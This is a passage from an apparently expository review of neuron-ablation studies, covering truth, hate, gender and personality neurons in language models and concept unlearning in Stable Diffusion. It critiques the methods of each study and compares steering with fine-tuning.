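A neuron that raises the probability of the true answer by 0.03 and lowers that of the false answer by 0.01 scores 0.04. If it raises both probabilities by 0.03, it scores 0, because it only makes the model more likely to reply with a letter. To count as a truth neuron, it had to be among the most influential neurons on at least 40% of the questions in one half of the data, and its average score had to be reliably above zero in the other half.

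Li and colleagues then set these neurons to zero and tested the models on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Truth neurons | Intact | Random neurons disabled | Truth neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
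| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones. However, guessing scores 50% on this test, and four of the six models ended up within a point of that, so they no longer distinguished true answers from false ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the suppression leads models towards untruthful answers, but only Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%, as a model that preferred false answers would.

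The choice of questions also makes it hard to tell what the neurons do. The experiment included only questions that the model answered correctly. This is reasonable, because a test can't reveal how a model represents a truth it hasn't learned, but it means that the true answer is always the one the model gives. A neuron that supports whichever answer the model gives would therefore score high, even if it had nothing to do with truth.

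Results from OLMo-2-7B give some reason to suspect that truth neurons support the answer a model prefers, whether or not it is true. The intact model scored 50.8% on TruthfulQA, so it was practically guessing, yet the method found 655 truth neurons in it, more than in any other model. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues tuned a threshold by hand for each model, but so many neurons for truth would still be surprising in a model that performed this poorly. Disabling the neurons on questions that a model gets wrong could settle the matter. The model should become more confident in its mistake if the neurons support truth, and less confident if they support its preferred answer.

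Li and colleagues also tested the models on two other question sets. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz they converted to two options per question, fell in all six models, by between 0.6 and 11.3 points. Accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, fell in five of the six. The effect therefore extends to new questions, although they did not disable random neurons for comparison in these tests.

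The MMLU result could also be a side effect. OLMo-2-7B dropped from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Li and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the neurons encode truthfulness in general, but losing the general ability to answer multiple-choice questions would produce the same drops. To show that the damage is limited to truthfulness, they would need to test a task that does not depend on picking the true option, such as translating a sentence or correcting its grammar.

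### Neurons for hate and gender

*NEAT* looks for neurons associated with a concept in GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights. For hate speech, the researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the average back into the model as if it were a word. They measured how much disabling each neuron changed the log-probabilities of hateful words. To save time, they calculated this effect directly from the neuron's own layer and skipped the later layers.

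They disabled the ten highest-scoring neurons and tested how well GPT-2 predicted the last token of each of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct token was 0.000005. This is lower than the 0.00002 it would have received if the model had given all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The margin was similar on all ten sentences.

The model seems to have lost its ability to predict text, although the researchers present the result as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech. They do not report whether the last tokens were hateful words, and they did not test the damaged model on harmless sentences. The ten test sentences also came from the 2,000 used to find the neurons. Disabling ten neurons chosen by the size of their weights left the correct token with a probability of 0.987, so removing ten neurons doesn't necessarily break the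 model. But that comparison doesn't show whether the ten neurons identified for hate speech are specific to it.

The gender experiment is more informative. The researchers looked for neurons that affect masculine words more than feminine ones, and the reverse. If $\Delta \log p(t)$ is the change in the log-probability of word $t$ when a neuron is disabled, its masculine score is

$$E = \sum_{t \in \text{masculine}} |\Delta \log p(t)| - \sum_{t \in \text{feminine}} |\Delta \log p(t)|$$

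They then gave the model short biographies and compared the total probability of masculine words with that of feminine words as the next word. The table shows how often the more probable gender was correct:

| Neurons disabled | Biographies of men | Biographies of women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 masculine | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 masculine | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 feminine | 97.6% | 13.9% |
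| 11 feminine | 96.5% | 2.9% |

This is a large change in the predicted direction. The biographies came from a separate test set, so the effect also holds on new inputs. But the measure compares only gendered words with one another, so a model that had become very unlikely to write any of them would get the same score if the balance between them were the same. The intervention also makes the model refer to almost everyone as a woman, or almost everyone as a man, which is not what someone trying to reduce bias would want.

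The researchers tested bias itself on 561 pairs of sentences about Indian society, in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses it. The intact model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 61.3% of pairs. Disabling one masculine and one feminine neuron together reduced this to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%, and disabling 11 feminine neurons reduced it to 50.1%. However, a model that ranked the sentences at random would also score about 50%. One would also have to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text to know whether the bias has gone or the model has stopped understanding the sentences.

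### Personality traits

Even when an intervention changes a concept inside a model, the output may stay the same. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) measured both the internal change and the output in Llama-3-8B, using the 60 statements of a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits into which psychologists commonly divide personality. The model had to name the trait that each statement describes, such as extraversion. Because this task tests whether the model recognises traits, a successful intervention would not make the model itself more extraverted.

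To find the neurons for a trait, Harada and Hamada ranked the statements by each neuron's activation and calculated the ranking's average precision. At each statement that describes the trait, this calculation takes the share of statements up to and including that one that describe the trait, then averages these shares. If two of five statements describe extraversion and they rank first and third for a neuron, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they ranked fourth and fifth, it would be (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or 0.33.

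They changed the activations of the top 30% of neurons for a trait, a far larger share than in the other studies here. They boosted neurons by fixing each one at a value near the top of its range, and suppressed them by fixing each one near the bottom. They measured the internal signal with a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the trait from the activations in layer 16.

Boosting the neurons for a target trait moved the probe's answer to that trait and rarely to any other. Boosting them while suppressing the neurons for the correct trait worked better, with success rates above 80% for some traits. Suppression alone, the closest of the three methods to disabling, moved about four answers to other wrong traits for every one it moved to the target. If answers moved at random among the four remaining traits, three would go to other wrong traits for every one that went to the target,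 so suppressing the correct trait's neurons did not favour the target.

The model's written answers were harder to change. Boosting and suppressing neurons throughout the network moved the answer to the target trait in about half of cases at best. Extraversion was the easiest to produce, and attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often gave "extraversion" instead. When Harada and Hamada changed only layer 16, where the probe had responded strongly, the success rate for written answers was close to zero.

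Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract or dilute the change. The probe may also make the change look more important than it is. It is trained on 60 statements but takes thousands of activations as input, so many different probes could fit those statements equally well, and the model's later layers may not use the same combination of activations as any of them.

The experiment used the same statements to choose the neurons and to measure the change, so it does not test whether the effect holds on new inputs. It also examines only the first word of the answer. Harada and Hamada do not compare their neurons with a random 30% of neurons, so some of the scattering under suppression may come simply from altering so many at once.

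### A small set of essential neurons

Work on choosing training data provides another case in which disabling very few neurons did a lot of damage. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes each text by the neurons that respond to it most strongly in every layer, a list that the researchers call its neuron-activated graph. They measure a neuron's impact by how much its layer's output changes when they disable it. Each neuron produces one number in that output, so the impact is simply the size of its activation:

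$$\text{Imp}(k) = |h^\top W_k|$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input and $W_k$ holds the neuron's weights.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers disabled 20 high-impact neurons per layer, or 0.12% of all neurons, and tested the model on six benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 60.6% to 37.1%. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 60.4%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 0.3%.

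The damage is greater than it appears from the average score, because five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. Three have four options and two have two. TriviaQA has none, so guessing would score about 29% on average across the six. The model therefore lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing (23.5 of 31.4 points).

This shows that a few neurons can be essential, but not that they are essential to a particular skill. The published scores do not show whether disabling the neurons for quiz questions would leave story completion unaffected. The method also selects neurons with large activations, so setting them to zero changes the layer more than zeroing random neurons typically would. Some may be strongly active on almost any text, and later layers may depend on that activity always being present. Mean ablation would help distinguish this from a loss of information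 about the task.

The neuron lists were useful for choosing training data. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text whose neuron lists resembled those of example questions from a benchmark. These models averaged 49.8%, compared with 44.9% for models trained on random text. Disabling the neurons, by contrast, only reduced a model's performance.

### Van Gogh and the dogs

The effect of disabling neurons is easier to check in image generators, because anyone can see whether a concept is still in the picture. Stable Diffusion, the model in the next experiment, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. The text prompt guides these steps through cross-attention layers, which match parts of the emerging picture with words in the prompt.

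Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, looked for "concept neurons" in these layers. By their definition, a concept neuron is a single weight, whereas a neuron elsewhere in this field is a unit that many weights feed into. They generated pictures of a concept and scored how well they matched the prompt with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. A weight $\theta_i$ counted as a concept neuron if a small change to it would affect this score unusually strongly:

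$$\left|\frac{\partial\, \text{CLIPScore}}{\partial \theta_i}\right| > \mu + 2\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sensitivities.

Deactivating the 23 concept neurons found for Van Gogh's style removed the style, but it also damaged unrelated pictures, including one of a realistic man. The model still drew dogs after all 14 concept neurons found for dogs were deactivated. The evidence is sample pictures, without counts of how many pictures lost the style, still showed a dog or were damaged in other ways.

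Neither result amounts to control. Disabling the Van Gogh neurons changed the target but also changed other things, and disabling the dog neurons changed the target too little. Mansi and colleagues suggest that the side effects occurred because the same neurons also carry unrelated concepts. They think dogs still appeared because information about dogs is spread across the network.

The selection method may also have missed important weights, because a gradient shows the effect of a tiny change to a weight, and setting the weight to zero can be a much larger change. It is not entirely clear what Mansi and colleagues deactivated. Cross-attention layers contain millions of weights, so 14 or 23 is a surprisingly small number to exceed the threshold. The researchers may have counted much larger groups of weights, such as attention heads, since they also show sensitivities averaged over heads.

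Because deactivation harmed other pictures in one case and left the concept intact in the other, they argue for fine-tuning instead. They also found that the set of important weights changed after every update, so at each training step their method finds the current concept neurons and updates only those:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for a concept neuron and 0 for every other weight, and $\alpha$ is the step size. One part of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ weakens the target concept, and another penalises worse results on other pictures. The method recalculates $M$ after each update, so it can target weights that become important only once others have lost their influence.

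### Why damage is easier than direction

A feed-forward block's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, $\sum_k m_k \mathbf{v}_k$, where $m_k$ is neuron $k$'s activation and $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the fixed direction in which it pushes the model's internal state. Disabling neuron $j$ with zero ablation subtracts $m_j \mathbf{v}_j$ from this sum. This removes the neuron's contribution on the current input but cannot add anything new, and it has no effect if the neuron was inactive.

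Removing one thing a skill depends on is often enough to damage it. To answer a quiz question, a model has to understand the question, recall the answer and write it in the right form, and disrupting any of these steps can lower its accuracy. Making the model give a particular different answer by disabling neurons is much harder, because the remaining neurons must happen to support that answer. This may be why Harada and Hamada scattered the answers by suppressing a trait's neurons, but had to boost neurons to move the answers to a chosen trait.

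A concept can also survive disabling because several parts of the network support it independently, like the duplicate neurons that leave-one-out tests miss. Someone who wants to stop a model drawing dogs may have to disable many neurons before its drawings of dogs change. If each of those neurons also helps to draw cats or wolves, the model may get worse at drawing those animals first.

Later layers can also make up for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron adds more when the early signal is weak:

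| Early neuron | Later neuron | Early contribution | Later contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Disabled | Free to respond | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Disabled | Held at its original value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Disabling the early neuron lowers the score by only 2, although it had contributed 4. Disabling it while holding the later neuron at its original value lowers the score by the full 4, and the difference between the two drops measures the repair. Harada and Hamada's comparison doesn't include this step, so it can't establish that self-repair blocked their intervention. NEAT's scores leave out later layers, so they would rank this early neuron by its contribution of 4 rather than by the drop of 2 that disabling it causes in the working model.

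Disabling a neuron that serves several concepts can affect all of them. NeuronLens, which disables a neuron only within part of its activation range, reduces this problem in language models but doesn't eliminate it. In the image experiments, Mansi and colleagues found that when they left out the part of the loss that protects other pictures, fine-tuning a model to forget dogs also damaged its pictures of cats, but not those of mountains or rocks.

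One could try to protect cats by removing only the part of the dog signal that does not affect them. How well this works depends on how much the two concepts overlap. Suppose a layer represents dogs by the direction (1, 0) and cats by (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting (1, 0) removes a dog signal of 1 but also lowers the cat score by 0.6. To leave the cat score unchanged, one must first take out the part of the change that lies along the cat direction:

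$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Subtracting this new vector doesn't change the cat score, but it lowers the dog score by only 0.64, so about a third of the dog signal remains. With only these two directions available, removing more of the dog signal must also reduce the model's ability to draw cats.

Some unwanted outputs combine several concepts, such as Mansi and colleagues' example of a child drinking alcohol. Disabling every neuron for children and every neuron for alcohol would prevent that picture, but also many harmless ones. Mansi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model against such combinations. With four combinations removed, the CLIP score on the target prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1, while the score on other prompts fell only to 30.7.

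### Steering and fine-tuning

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour can also use a steering vector, a direction that they add to its activations while it runs. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's internal state, $\mathbf{v}$ the chosen direction and $\beta$ the strength, the new state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \beta\mathbf{v}$$

Disabling a neuron is a restricted form of steering, because the neuron's output weights fix the direction of the change and its activation fixes the strength. With a steering vector, a researcher can choose both, and can strengthen a concept as well as weaken it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can also teach the model what to produce in place of the concept.

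Mansi and colleagues compared many steering and fine-tuning methods for removing nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion. SLD and SAFREE steer the model away from unwanted content, and SAeUron intervenes on sparse autoencoder features, all without changing the weights. ESD fine-tunes the cross-attention layers, and SalUn fine-tunes weights chosen once at the start. The two middle columns give the share of pictures that an automatic detector flagged, first with prewritten prompts and then with prompts that an attacker optimised against the modified model. The last column gives a score for how well pictures match harmless prompts, with a maximum of 1.

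| Method | Prepared prompts | Optimised prompts | Match with harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 79.7% | 0.813 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 11.5% | 47.9% | 0.720 |
| SAFREE | 3.4% | 28.2% | 0.790 |
| SAeUron | 2.4% | 19.7% | 0.749 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 76.1% | 0.805 |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 32.0% | 0.735 |
| Mansi and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.808 |

Fine-tuning is not always better. SAFREE and SAeUron blocked far more nudity than ESD, though ESD kept pictures closer to harmless prompts. Mansi and colleagues' method is the only one in the table that does well on all three measures. However, they ran the comparison themselves, and elsewhere in the paper they report higher rates for the same version of their method: 0.8% on prepared prompts and 4.9% on optimised ones. Those rates would still be the lowest in the table. The optimised prompts matter because a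 concept that seems to be gone may only be harder to reach, and a person who wants the forbidden picture will keep trying after one failure.

Selective removal also had limits in Mansi and colleagues' fine-tuned model. On 300 prompts that asked for various objects in the style of Van Gogh, removal lowered a score for the style from 0.88 to 0.18, but it also lowered the score for the requested objects from 0.93 to 0.82. The losses were mainly in roses, flowers, trees and other natural subjects. Mansi and colleagues suspect that the model links these with Van Gogh because he painted them often.

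The comparison does not include disabling the concept neurons, so it can't show how much worse that would do on the same prompts. None of the language-model experiments described here compares disabling neurons with a steering vector or fine-tuning on the same task either. Harada and Hamada's boosting is the nearest equivalent to steering, and it moved the model's internal signal towards a chosen trait when suppression did not. A direct comparison in a language model should adjust each method until all of them reduce the target behaviour by the same amount, then measure what else changes in the model's text.
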